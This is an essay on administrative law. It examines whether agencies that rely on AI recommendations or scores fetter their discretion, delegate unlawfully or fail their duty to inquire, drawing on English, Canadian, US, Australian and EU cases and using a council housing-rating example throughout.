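In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Jordan Ascher and John Lewis, lawyers at the policy group Governing for Impact, argue that American law probably requires substantive human involvement when agencies use AI. Their extreme case is a plan from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal to deregulate and 0.01 seconds of review per public comment, or about 17 minutes for 100,000 comments.

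They make four arguments:

- Courts already require agencies that rely on mathematical models to explain their assumptions and defend their methods. An agency that relies on a language model should likewise have to explain how it chose, prompted and checked it.
- The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies adopt rules only after considering what people submit, and courts expect reasons that come from real deliberation. An official who approves the software's answer in 12 minutes has not deliberated.
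- The D.C. Circuit has said that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. A language model could produce equally skewed ones.
- Officials must not have unalterably closed minds. A model that someone has instructed to defend a proposal may be unable to concede that a comment is right.

Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and admit that full rubber-stamping may be unrealistic. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies will still need human lawyers and experts to do substantial work, and the EPA says people must supervise comment processing.

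The arguments themselves are also open to objection. The duty to explain a method requires an agency to justify its software, but an agency with a well-tested model might do that without much human deliberation. As for the argument about closed minds, the legal test concerns the official's mind, and she could read with an open mind a draft from a model whose conclusions are hard to change, just as she could read a brief from a lawyer whose job was to defend the rule. And since the Supreme Court refused in *Little Sisters* to add an open-mindedness test to the Act, the government could argue that a rule with sound reasons and a full reply to every significant comment meets the Act, whoever or whatever drafted it.

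A defender of AI could add that human officials set a low standard, since they may already be committed to their proposals. Another piece in Notice & Comment accepts that officials may be committed in this way but argues that AI could make the problem worse. An official who has to write the defence of a rule may discover that she doesn't believe it, and she loses that chance if software writes the first draft.

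The argument that the Act requires comments to be considered holds up best against these objections. It fits the statute's wording and does not depend on language models making mistakes. But it does not support a ban. Software can sort comments, find duplicates and draft replies, as long as an official with the power to change the rule engages with the significant points before the rule becomes final. If the comments are processed only by a model instructed to rebut them, nobody who could have changed the rule has considered them, however good the replies are.

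## Treating a recommendation as binding

An official can read every significant point herself and still treat the software's recommendation as final. The authority may then be fettering its discretion with a rigid policy, or letting somebody else dictate the decision. Judges developed the rules against both in disputes about policies written by people and about human colleagues, so a court that applies them to software has to decide what an automated recommendation most resembles.

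### The £25 rule

The leading case on fettering, the House of Lords' *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), concerned grants for gas cylinders. A 1966 Act let the Board of Trade make grants towards new industrial plant, normally at 20% of the cost. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on cylinders at about £20 each, so roughly £800,000 was at stake. The Board had a rule against grants for items that cost less than £25.

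The company argued that a minister with a discretion could not make a rule about how he would use it. Lord Reid disagreed. He thought that a ministry with a multitude of similar applications would almost certainly develop "a policy so precise that it could well be called a rule". He had no objection to this, provided the ministry was always willing to listen to "anyone with something new to say". The ministry did not have to hold an oral hearing. Its officials had carefully considered everything the company sent them, so the £25 rule was lawful.

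The exception can be narrow. In *Re Findlay* (1984), the House of Lords upheld a Home Secretary's policy of refusing parole in all but exceptional cases. An authority may therefore begin with a strong presumption and need not consider a familiar argument afresh. But the housing applicant's letter about her violent former partner is new, because the software never processed it. An officer who refuses to let it affect the decision does what Lord Reid said an authority must not do.

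### The other minister's objection

The main case on dictation is *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970). A company wanted to dig gravel from good farmland at Walton-on-Thames, and appealed to the housing minister when it could not get planning permission. The minister's policy was to refuse permission on such land unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister dismissed the appeal. Mr Justice Willis quashed that decision because the housing minister, through his policy, had handed the effective decision to a minister who had no power to make it. The housing minister could have consulted his colleague, given the objection great weight and agreed with it, but he could not treat it as final.

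A later dispute about another body's score had the opposite outcome. The Audit Commission, which graded English councils, planned to let a poor rating from the social care inspectors limit a council's overall grade, and Ealing council objected. A case note on *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* records that the Commission could properly use the rating because the inspectors had the appropriate skills. The Commission had also decided for itself how much the rating should count, and it was setting general criteria, whereas the housing minister was deciding one company's appeal. A council could cite the Ealing case to defend its use of a well-tested score, but that would be harder if its own scheme promised to look at each applicant's circumstances.

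### If the recommendation is like a policy

On this comparison, the council has in effect told its staff how to treat applicants with certain characteristics. The officer may follow the rating in ordinary cases as long as she is willing to listen to something new. The comparison works well for software that applies rules people have written, such as ten points for overcrowding. Anyone can read the rule, ask what it is for, and explain why their case falls outside its purpose.

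It works badly for a model that has learned from data. Williams explains in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* that such a model relies on statistical correlations, whatever their cause. She gives the example of a marketing company that found HP Sauce was the favourite brand of people who voted for Brexit. A model could use sauce purchases to predict votes, even though they aren't a reason for voting either way.

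British Oxygen could argue that a limit presumably meant to keep out trivial claims made no sense for a firm buying about 200,000 cylinders, but the housing applicant cannot make that kind of argument because nobody has given a reason for her low score. She can only point to a fact the model lacked or say its answer is wrong. The officer cannot judge either point without forming her own view of the application, so she cannot follow the rating first and look for exceptions afterwards.

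Williams doubts that a model with hundreds of inputs gives applicants more individual attention than a £25 limit does, and compares such models with the use of vemurafenib, a cancer drug that works only on tumours with a particular mutation. Doctors test each patient for the mutation before prescribing the drug. But an authority that puts an applicant in a narrowly defined group usually makes no further check that she belongs there, and often cannot.

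The comparison with a policy is more useful when applied to the council's instructions about the software. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that an algorithm does not itself exercise discretion. Its output may be unpredictable or even random, but only within limits its designers have fixed, and randomness is not judgment. People exercise discretion when they decide whether to use an algorithm, choose and design it, enter the information and act on the result. A claimant should therefore look for the fetter in those decisions. Even with a sophisticated model, the council is refusing to listen if officers need permission to depart from a rating and managers never give it.

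### If it is like an expert's advice

Officials may lawfully rely on experts, even routinely. Singapore's registration fee for cars was a percentage of their market value, and for over 40 years the registrar of vehicles had used the customs authority's valuations. An importer complained that the registrar had fettered her discretion by doing so. In *Registrar of Vehicles v Komoco Motors* (2008), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that she could treat the valuations as correct unless someone showed otherwise. She had considered the importer's arguments, and the importer could also dispute a valuation with the customs authority. Once she had accepted the value, working out the fee was only arithmetic. The court contrasted her task with that of a port authority, which has to weigh several factors when deciding which ships get a berth.

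An official who relies on an expert should make sure that the expert is competent on the question and deal with any reason to doubt the advice. The European Commission did neither when it followed its expert group's opinion on the Munich university's microscope.

The housing officer's task is more like allocating berths than calculating a fee. She also can't question a bare score as she could question a colleague. If he had seen only the form, she could ask him whether the violence changed his advice. Some software can now produce an explanation in words, but she would need to know whether it describes how the software produced the score.

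English courts have accepted formulas that officials can depart from. Councils use resource allocation systems to estimate how much money a disabled person needs for care. Williams notes that courts upheld these systems largely because councils treated the figure as "only a starting point" and were flexible enough about the final sum.

### If it is like a subordinate's work

If the software resembles a junior member of staff, the issue is delegation, or passing a legal power to someone else. Ministers cannot personally exercise all the powers Parliament gives them. Since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), English courts have let civil servants decide in a minister's name, because the minister remains answerable to Parliament. Other public bodies usually need statutory authority to delegate a decision, but they can ask others to do the preparatory work. In 1975, for example, the Court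 of Appeal allowed the Race Relations Board to use a committee for its investigations. A council could likewise use software to organise its housing files.

Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, argues that the rule against delegation, which is meant to keep discretion and political accountability for it with the right decision-maker, now allows a great deal of delegation within government. Butler concludes that there are serious difficulties in applying the rule to algorithmic decisions. A court used to approving delegation from minister to official to junior official might see delegation to software as one more step.

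Sales warns against assuming that a minister's implied authority to act through officials extends to an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person covers a machine. Legislators will very often not have considered the question. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, likewise finds that public law by default places responsibility for a statutory power on a human being who bears political and social responsibility.

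The comparison with a subordinate fails when it comes to that responsibility. A clerk can use judgment, and her manager can ask her to explain herself, discipline her for carelessness, and expect her to refer unusual cases. McCann would let an authority hand a decision to an algorithm only if the law leaves little room for judgment. In Vancouver, the city must license a dog once its owner has paid and supplied the required information, so software could issue the licence. Deciding whether a dog is aggressive enough to need a muzzle takes discretion, so the city should not delegate that decision to software.

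### If it is a piece of evidence

An official must consider relevant evidence but can usually decide how much weight it deserves. The Wisconsin Supreme Court treated a risk score roughly this way in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. As Williams explains, the court held that judges may not use such a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and must state other factors that independently support the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence. Judges can easily comply with the ruling because they can nearly always list other factors, even if the score was what persuaded them.

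A score is also unlike ordinary evidence. If a witness says that the former partner moved away last year, the applicant can contradict him. A score is an inference from information that may already be in the file, so the officer may count the same facts twice. The label "low priority" is a conclusion on the question that the scheme gave to the officer, so it is not evidence of any fact. A prediction would be easier to treat as evidence. If the screen showed that eight in a hundred applicants with similar forms became homeless within six months, the officer would learn something about a group and could weigh it against the letter's account of one member.

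Despite these difficulties, evidence is the safest comparison for an officer deciding a single case, because it lets her decide how much weight to give the recommendation and what to conclude. She can give it no weight if the letter shows that the form was wrong.

### Agreeing with the software and surrendering to it

If the software is reasonably accurate, an officer who weighs its rating properly will still agree with it most of the time. In a 2018 passage reproduced in slides from the University of Otago, Marion Oswald described the unlawful kind of agreement, in which officials "rely unthinkingly upon an algorithmic result". Oswald thought this could amount to fettering or illegal delegation, which Zerilli and colleagues also describe, and that the officials' authority could also have predetermined the decision "by surrendering its judgment". That supports applying the closed-mind cases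 to an official who had no view of her own.

McCann gives an example of lawful agreement. An animal charity in British Columbia uses an algorithm to recommend whether to approve, reject or look further into people who apply to adopt a dog. An employee studies the parts of the form the algorithm has highlighted, looks over the rest for reasons to disagree, finds none and follows the recommendation. McCann thinks the employee has exercised discretion. That seems right when the form contains nearly everything that matters. The housing officer has a harder task, because her scheme requires her to decide what priority the applicant should have, not whether to depart from a rating.

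Working conditions can also make a recommendation binding. McCann draws on Canadian cases about tribunals whose members discuss draft decisions with colleagues to keep them consistent. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed voluntary discussion, but objected when a tribunal's procedure pressed members towards a consensus among people who had not heard the case. McCann argues by analogy that an agency should not make its staff use an algorithm unless the legislature has told it to, and that it should not set targets that staff can meet only by relying on one. For example, a housing officer with four minutes for each file may have the formal power to change a rating but not enough time to find out whether she should.

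Sales insists that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". He wants authorities to examine how staff interact with the software and how their organisation works, so that their judgment does not weaken through lack of use. He also cites Jennifer Cobbe's *Administrative Law and the Machines of Government* (2019), which takes the more restrictive position that courts may find automated systems unsuitable for decisions that usually need case-by-case discretion, or for policies likely to need exceptions, if the algorithm is not sensitive enough to differences between cases.

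Williams thinks even a genuine human check may not be enough. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the police stressed that two people, including an officer, had to confirm a facial recognition match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal was unpersuaded, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The case concerned the equality duty, not fettering, but a housing applicant could make the same reply to a council that relies on the mere presence of an officer.

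### The case for following the recommendation

A council could reply that these rules undervalue consistency. Suppose two women with the same history write the same letter, and one officer raises the priority while another leaves it alone. The women's chances of a home then depend on which officer handled their case. Homes are scarce, so every applicant who moves up pushes others down, including people who did not know a letter might help. A good tool would at least apply one standard to all of them.

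The law supports much of this argument. Sales (2025), in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, counts consistency among the values of public law and points out that no official in a large welfare or immigration system can check her reasoning against every past decision. In his lecture to government lawyers, he adds that the UK Supreme Court has sometimes given applicants a right to have an authority apply its own policy to them. The University of Oxford law faculty's blog (2017) goes further and compares machine learning to the weights and measures governments have long relied on. On that view, existing law can accommodate machine learning as long as responsible officials use it appropriately.

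Courts have sometimes put consistency ahead of a sympathetic claim. In *EK (Ivory Coast)* (2014), a student applied to stay in the UK under a points-based system. Her college had withdrawn its sponsorship by mistake, so she lost the points and the Home Office refused her application. The Court of Appeal upheld the refusal by a majority that included Sales, then a judge of that court. Williams fears that automated systems will push officials towards this approach, which favours speed and routine even if the result for one person is unjust.

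But consistency requires officials to treat like cases alike, and software can compare only the information it has. Two applicants whose forms match may face very different levels of danger. Sales quotes an earlier English judgment, under which an authority may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases". The comparison with weights and measures is much more helpful to a council that uses software to count months on a waiting list than to one that uses it to assess need, which has no agreed unit.

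A system can apply a rule consistently and still produce unreasonable results. *R (Johnson) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020) concerned Universal Credit, which the department reduces each month according to the wages a claimant receives that month. If a payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, the software could count two salaries in one month and none in the next. The government defended the rule as a simple way to automate awards for millions of people. Sales recounts that the Court of Appeal held the rule irrational because of the hardship it caused.

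The council's argument does justify a presumption in favour of a reliable rating. An officer may follow the rating unless something in the file gives her reason to depart from it, and she may have to explain a departure so that other applicants get the same treatment. She would still have a decision to make, unlike the housing minister in *Lavender*.

### When no person decides

Some systems leave out the officer altogether. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a decision needs a human mind. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax officer entered information into a computer system, which generated a letter that appeared to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 covering both. He paid it, but the tax office then said that the letter was a mistake and that nobody had agreed to waive the remaining interest.

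Two of the three judges ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it, and that the officer had never reached the conclusion in the letter. Justice Kerr dissented. In *Addressing Disconnection*, Huggins quotes his remark that complex decisions made without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional". Kerr thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to this change.

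Huggins argues that the majority's test leaves a gap, because agencies now make many decisions with little or no human input. If a wholly automated refusal is not legally a decision, the person refused may have trouble finding anything to challenge. The majority's result is easier to defend on the facts of the case, since nobody had authorised the software to settle tax debts. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's. These provisions establish who is responsible for the decision, but they don't require anyone to consider what the affected person has to say.

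In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor evaluative judgment. A companion amendment to section 24 requires an authority that uses automation to consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the automated procedure would not have found. The authority must therefore be open to new information even when the law leaves it nothing to judge. Data-protection law places separate limits on decisions made without human involvement.

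Section 35a would stop a German authority from replacing the housing officer with software. If the law allowed it, whether the software could keep an open mind would depend on the kind of software. A scoring model that accepts only ticked boxes could not, because the applicant cannot enter her letter. A language model could read the letter and raise her priority. If an open mind is a disposition to change a view when given a good reason, it is hard to see why a language model could not have one. The council could test for it more easily than it could test an officer, by running the same file with and without the sentence about the violence.

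Such a test would also have to show that bad reasons made no difference. A model that raised the priority because the letter was long, or because it contained hidden instructions, would be persuadable without being open-minded. The model would also have to respond to good reasons of a kind nobody had thought to test.

Those who regard open-mindedness as a human quality are partly defending other values. Groves's description of fairness as a set of "human responses", which Sales adopts, concerns the applicant's dignity and her experience of being heard by another person. McCann wants someone who is personally committed to the decision and its effects on her. These are good reasons to keep an officer, even one who is harder to persuade than the model, but they do not show that a machine cannot respond properly to new information.

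In *British Oxygen*, Lord Reid said that an authority may sometimes have to listen to a substantial argument for changing the policy itself. Suppose the council's scheme gives no extra priority to people fleeing a former partner unless the police have recorded an assault. The model might treat everything in the letter as true and still have to apply that rule. The applicant's best argument would then be that the rule is wrong, and she would need to put that argument to someone with the power to change the rule.

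## What an official must know about the system

An officer may have the authority to depart from a rating but no basis for doing so, because she cannot tell when the software is likely to be wrong. If she knows only that it is usually accurate, she has no reason to doubt its rating on one file more than on another. The duty to inquire in English law may help her, because it requires a public body to take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs to decide rationally.

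### The grammar schools of Tameside

The duty comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976). A Labour council near Manchester had planned to end selection by ability at its five grammar schools. The Conservatives won the council in May 1976 after campaigning to keep them. They had to fill about 240 grammar school places from 783 applicants by September, and proposed to choose pupils using school reports, records and interviews. Teachers' unions told their members not to cooperate. The education secretary could overrule the council only if he was satisfied that it was acting unreasonably. On 11 June he ordered it to carry out Labour's plan.

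The Lords held that the order was unlawful. Lord Diplock said that a court should ask whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" to answer it correctly. The right question was whether any sensible council could have gone ahead despite the unions' threat. Nothing in the minister's letter showed that he had considered this, or whether head teachers would keep refusing once he had declined to intervene.

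Later courts took the duty to inquire from Lord Diplock's second question, although he decided the case on the first. Lord Salmon said more about missing information. He cited evidence that the London borough of Barnet used to select 850 pupils from about 3,000 in ten working days, and found it incredible that the department did not know such facts.

A housing officer who receives a letter about an applicant's violent former partner should ask what priority the applicant should have, not whether the letter justifies departing from the system's "low priority" rating. To answer that question, she also needs to know what the rating measures.

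### How much inquiry the law demands

Courts set a low standard for an official's inquiries. The High Court's *Plantagenet Alliance Ltd -v- The Secretary of State for Justice & Others* (2014) concerned the bones of King Richard III, which archaeologists had dug up under a government licence. The licence provided for reburial in Leicester Cathedral. A group that included distant relatives of the king argued that, once tests had confirmed the bones were his, the minister should have consulted the public about where to rebury them.

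The group lost. The court held that a public body decides for itself how to inquire and how far to go, and that judges should not intervene merely because more inquiry would have been sensible. A challenge succeeds only if the missing information was so important that no reasonable person who knew what the decision-maker knew could have decided without it. The minister knew the rival arguments for Leicester and York and the views of the Queen and the Church, and the group's barrister could not name any significant fact the minister lacked.

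In *Balajigari v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the Court of Appeal (2019) applied the same principles to migrants whom the Home Office had refused permission to settle because it suspected them of lying about their earnings. Their lawyer argued that the Home Office should have asked the tax authority, which distinguishes carelessness from deliberate misstatement, how it had treated the errors in their tax returns. The court held that the Home Office could ask but did not have to, partly because the applicants already knew how the tax authority had treated them. The court also required the Home Office to tell applicants of its suspicion and consider their answer before refusing them, which would give them a chance to pass that information on.

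That reason does not apply to information about software. The housing applicant can tell the council about her former partner, but she cannot tell it how often its software underrates women who leave the domestic abuse box blank. If a public body does not investigate its own tool, an applicant can hardly do so instead, because even specialists struggle to get this kind of information. The Legal Action Group describes how Public Law Project tried to learn about a Home Office tool that picks out marriages to investigate as possible shams. Public Law Project made several requests between 2020 and 2022, and one internal review took nearly eight months. The Home Office disclosed only two of the tool's eight criteria, the couple's age difference and their shared travel arrangements.

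The procedure in *Balajigari* would still help with gaps in an individual file. If the council told the applicant that it was inclined to keep her at low priority because her form mentioned no abuse, she could explain why the box was blank before it decided.

### Does the duty cover the tool itself?

Huq argued in December 2026 that where AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should go beyond the facts of the case to whether the system is suitable and reliable. How far the authority must inquire depends on the statute and on how, and how much, its officials rely on the system. A council needs to know very little about software that puts files in date order, but it should know a good deal more about a system whose ratings of need its officers usually adopt.

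The argument modestly extends existing law. An official already has to consider whether a human adviser is competent, and the European Commission lost the Munich microscope case partly because nothing showed that its experts were competent. Anyone who bases a decision on a rating assumes that the rating is good evidence. If she has no information about whether it is, she may lack something central to the decision, even if she knows every other fact in the file.

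Paul Craig, whose textbook *Administrative Law* reached its tenth edition in 2025, also wants a more demanding duty of inquiry where AI contributes significantly to a decision. By Huq's account, Craig doubts that the ordinary rationality standard is enough, and suggests that courts review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the ordinary standard is enough, because what a rational decision-maker needs to know already depends on the circumstances. Both think authorities should inquire more, but they disagree about when a court may intervene.

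Suppose the council tested its software on 300 old files, none involving domestic abuse, and the software agreed with officers in 92% of them. Under Huq's approach, the applicant must show that no reasonable council could have thought this test sufficient. Some judges would say that a reasonable council could have. Under Craig's approach, a judge could decide for herself whether the test was good enough, given what a woman in danger stands to lose.

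The difference may be smaller in practice, because English courts already apply the rationality standard more strictly when fundamental rights are at stake. Huq's approach is also easier for a court to adopt, since it changes no rule. But judges let public bodies decide how far to inquire partly because those bodies know their own work. Craig has the better argument on this point, because that is a poor reason for deference when a council has bought a tool from a company and knows little more about it than the judge does.

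Another difficulty with Huq's approach is that if the duty grows with reliance, a council has an incentive to say that its officers give the rating hardly any weight. The applicant could answer that the council put the rating at the top of the screen, but she would still need evidence of how officers used it.

### Three cases about what a public body knew

Courts have examined public bodies' knowledge of their tools in at least three well-known cases, though none of them turned on the *Tameside* duty.

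In the Supreme Court of Canada case *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The results were one factor in decisions about his security classification, parole and escorted absences. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. The service had known since 2000 of concerns that the tools might not work for Indigenous prisoners, but had done no research to find out.

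Ewert v Canada concerned a statute that required the Correctional Service of Canada to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it used about offenders was as accurate as possible. The trial judge accepted expert evidence that the service's assessment tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people. The expert could not say whether the bias was "subtle and tolerable" or "profound and intolerable". The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results.

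The Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling. It held, by seven to two, that the service had broken the statute by continuing to use the tools without checking them, when research was feasible and the concerns were credible and long-standing. Ewert did not have to prove that his scores were wrong for this claim, but his constitutional claims required evidence of how the tools performed on Indigenous prisoners, and they failed because there was too little. The two dissenting judges read the statute as a duty to keep accurate records, such as a correct note of each test score, not to research whether the tests worked.

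According to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language *Case in Brief* (2018), prison authorities must show that such tools are effective for Indigenous inmates. The judgment itself is slightly less demanding, since it requires them only to take all reasonable steps. It also rests on a prison statute, so an English housing applicant could cite it only as an example of good reasoning.

The police cameras in *Bridges* compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, argued among other things that the police had breached the public sector equality duty. *10 years on Nzolameso and Hotak* (Cornerstone Barristers, 2025) notes that authorities must perform this duty with an open mind, including in homelessness cases. The Court of Appeal found that the police had breached the duty because they had never tried to establish, themselves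 or through an independent check, whether the software was unacceptably biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The court thought that understandable, but held that it did not relieve the police of their own duty.

As in *Ewert*, the public body lost because it had not found out whether its software was biased, not because the court found that it was. This matters to claimants, who can rarely get the data to prove that a tool is wrong. *Bridges* goes further than *Ewert* in one respect, because the police lost without having had 18 years of warnings about their software. But the equality duty covers only certain characteristics, such as race, sex and disability. A council could meet it without knowing that its software performs badly for people who fill in forms in a hurry. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* considers both the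 equality duty and the *Tameside* duty as possible routes for challenging public bodies that fail to collect data. A claimant whose complaint was about hurried forms would need the *Tameside* duty.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a different approach in *Loomis*, where it required a written warning with any COMPAS score that a sentencing judge sees. The warning had to explain that:

- the company kept secret how it weighed the factors and calculated the scores;
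- the scores came from data about groups and could not identify a particular person as high-risk;
- some studies had raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately classified minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compared defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study validating it for Wisconsin's population;
- its developers had designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

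All of this is relevant, but it does not help a judge decide what to do with a particular score. A judge who reads that a tool may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders still does not know whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much. She may ignore the warning or discount every score by the same arbitrary amount. The court itself knew little about the tool. Justice Abrahamson complained in a concurring opinion that the lawyers could answer few of the court's questions about how COMPAS worked, and that her colleagues had then refused to let its maker file a brief.

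### What an officer needs to know

A housing officer could use more specific information of five kinds:

- She needs to know what the software predicted. "Low priority" might mean that people with similar forms rarely became homeless within six months, or that past officers rarely gave them extra priority. In the second case the rating describes officers' habits. If they used to overlook domestic abuse, the software has learned to overlook it too.
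- She needs to know for whom the council or the supplier tested the tool. Good results for single men in one city are weak evidence about mothers in a rural district.
- She needs its error rates in each direction, meaning how often it rates urgent cases as low and how often it rates ordinary cases as high.
- She needs to know which facts it never sees. This software reads the ticked boxes and nothing else, so it cannot have allowed for anything in the letter.
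- She needs to know how old its data are. A tool trained on applications from 2019 reflects the rents, the rules and the applicants of that year.

Suppliers often quote one figure for overall accuracy, which can hide the errors that matter. Williams gives the example of cancer detection, where a missed tumour may be a more serious mistake than a false alarm, so that the share of real cases a system finds can matter more than how often it is right overall. The same is true of housing. Suppose experienced officers reread 1,000 past applications in full and decide that 50 of them were urgent. They then compare their answers with the software's:

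| Software's rating | Officers found urgent need | Officers found no urgent need |
|---|---|---|
| Low priority | 30 | 870 |
| High priority | 20 | 80 |

In this invented example, the software was right in 890 of 1,000 cases, or 89%. Its "low priority" labels were correct 97% of the time, but it missed 30 of the 50 urgent cases. A program that labelled every case "low priority" would have been right 95% of the time and missed all 50.

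Even with the 97% figure, the officer does not know what to do with the file in front of her. Suppose that 40 of the 900 people with low ratings had, like this applicant, left the box about domestic abuse blank and sent a letter, and that 12 of those 40 were urgent. The rating was then wrong for 30% of this group and for about 2% of everyone else with a low rating. Forty files is a small sample, so the true figure might be 20% or 45%, but either is far above 2%. An officer who knows this has reason to read the letter closely and doubt the rating, and to trust low ratings in most other files unless something in them suggests otherwise.

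If the council produces these figures by treating officers' past decisions as the right answers, it measures only how well the software agrees with the officers, who may have been following an earlier rating. The problem is real, since the Home Office told Public Law Project that bias in the historical training data for its marriage tool was a continuing concern. Rereading the files without seeing the rating would give a better comparison, though experienced officers will disagree about some files.

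A tool that writes summaries or draft letters can err by leaving out something true or including something false. An officer should know how often it makes each error, and with what kinds of fact.

### Who has to find out

One objection is that no caseworker can audit a model. A housing officer lacks the training and access to the data, and she may have another 30 files to finish that week. Her council may not be much better placed. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that organisations which deploy AI often have less power and fewer resources than the companies that develop it, and are not in the best position to identify risks. A duty that nobody can perform would either stop councils from using helpful software or lead them to produce paperwork that nobody believes.

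A council officer cannot be expected to test the software herself, and she doesn't need to. A nurse cannot build or calibrate a blood glucose meter, but she knows that sugar on a patient's finger can give a false high reading, because the hospital and the manufacturer found that out and told her. In the same way, the council has to investigate the software and give its officers the results that bear on their decisions, in a form they can use.

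In the kava-kava case, the Court of Appeal refused to treat civil servants' knowledge as the minister's own. If the council's data team knows that the software doesn't take letters into account but the officer assumes it does, she may decide without a fact she needed. The council might reply that, unlike a minister with a department, it is a single legal body, so its staff's knowledge counts together. But the decision depends on what the officer weighs, and she cannot weigh something that only the data team knows.

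A usable note beside the rating could be as short as this: "This rating uses only the ticked boxes. Where the domestic abuse box is blank and the applicant has written a letter, about three in ten low ratings are wrong." From this note, unlike most of the *Loomis* warnings, the reader can learn which way the ratings err, roughly how often, and how to recognise the cases affected.

A council sometimes has the means to check whether a rating works. Rereading 300 files at ten minutes each would take officers 50 hours, and they would not need the supplier's code or training data. They could make sure the files include the kinds of case that worry them, such as domestic abuse. Councils that use the same product could share the work. A council can also refuse to buy software from a company that will not answer basic questions. If it still cannot find out whether a rating works, it should not let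 officers rely on that rating to decide who gets a home.

Information is of little use to an officer who cannot act on it. The Joint Committee wants people who review automated outcomes to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view of their own. In *Human rights in the loop*, a personal piece, the government scientific adviser Crick (2026) adds that reviewers need real permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available. For example, an officer who knows that three in ten of these ratings are wrong needs time to work out whether a particular rating is one of them.

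The council also has to keep the information up to date. When Public Law Project wrote to the Home Office again in early 2023, it learned that the marriage tool now used six criteria instead of eight, but not when or why they had changed. Housing software could change too, and if it began reading letters after an update, the note on the officer's screen would be wrong.

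## Statutory duties of meaningful human involvement

Data protection and AI legislation also covers what an official knows about a system and whether she can depart from its output. The common law test is whether the official kept an open mind, while the test under most of this legislation is whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The answer determines which rights the affected person can use.

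### Decisions based solely on automated processing

A French law of 1978 barred courts from relying on automated processing alone when a decision involved assessing someone's behaviour (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The EU adopted a broader rule in 1995. Its successor, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

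Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a person's involvement takes a decision outside it. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities issued in 2017, a reviewer who simply signs every output does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Lord Sales has suggested a very similar test for the lawful use of recommendations in British government.

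Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed suspected fraud before it deactivated certain drivers' accounts. In 2023 the court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. The Dutch data protection authority later investigated complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or poor customer reviews, and had permanently shut some out when the poor reviews continued. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports the fine, which the authority announced in October 2026 and Uber has appealed.

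### When a score is itself the decision

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some scores that people use to make decisions. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

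The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case. If only the refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not apply to the agency, and the applicant would have to ask for an explanation from a bank that had not calculated the score.

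The ruling would fit a council in an EU country that bought housing ratings from a company and nearly always followed them. It fits less well if the council runs the software itself, because the council can then explain both the rating and the refusal. But the council could still use an officer's signature to avoid Article 22, the kind of evasion that worried the court.

The court did not say how much reliance is too much. An officer who weighs every file and agrees with a good rating system 95% of the time has the same agreement rate as one who reads nothing and changes 5% of ratings at random. Unlike the open-mind test, the *SCHUFA* test depends on how far the score determines the result, so it could also cover the careful officer's decisions.

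In February 2025 the court also ruled that organisations must describe the procedure and principles they actually applied, as Rijo notes. An organisation that claims trade secrecy must submit the claim to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse to answer. A housing applicant could use this right to learn that the software never processed her letter.

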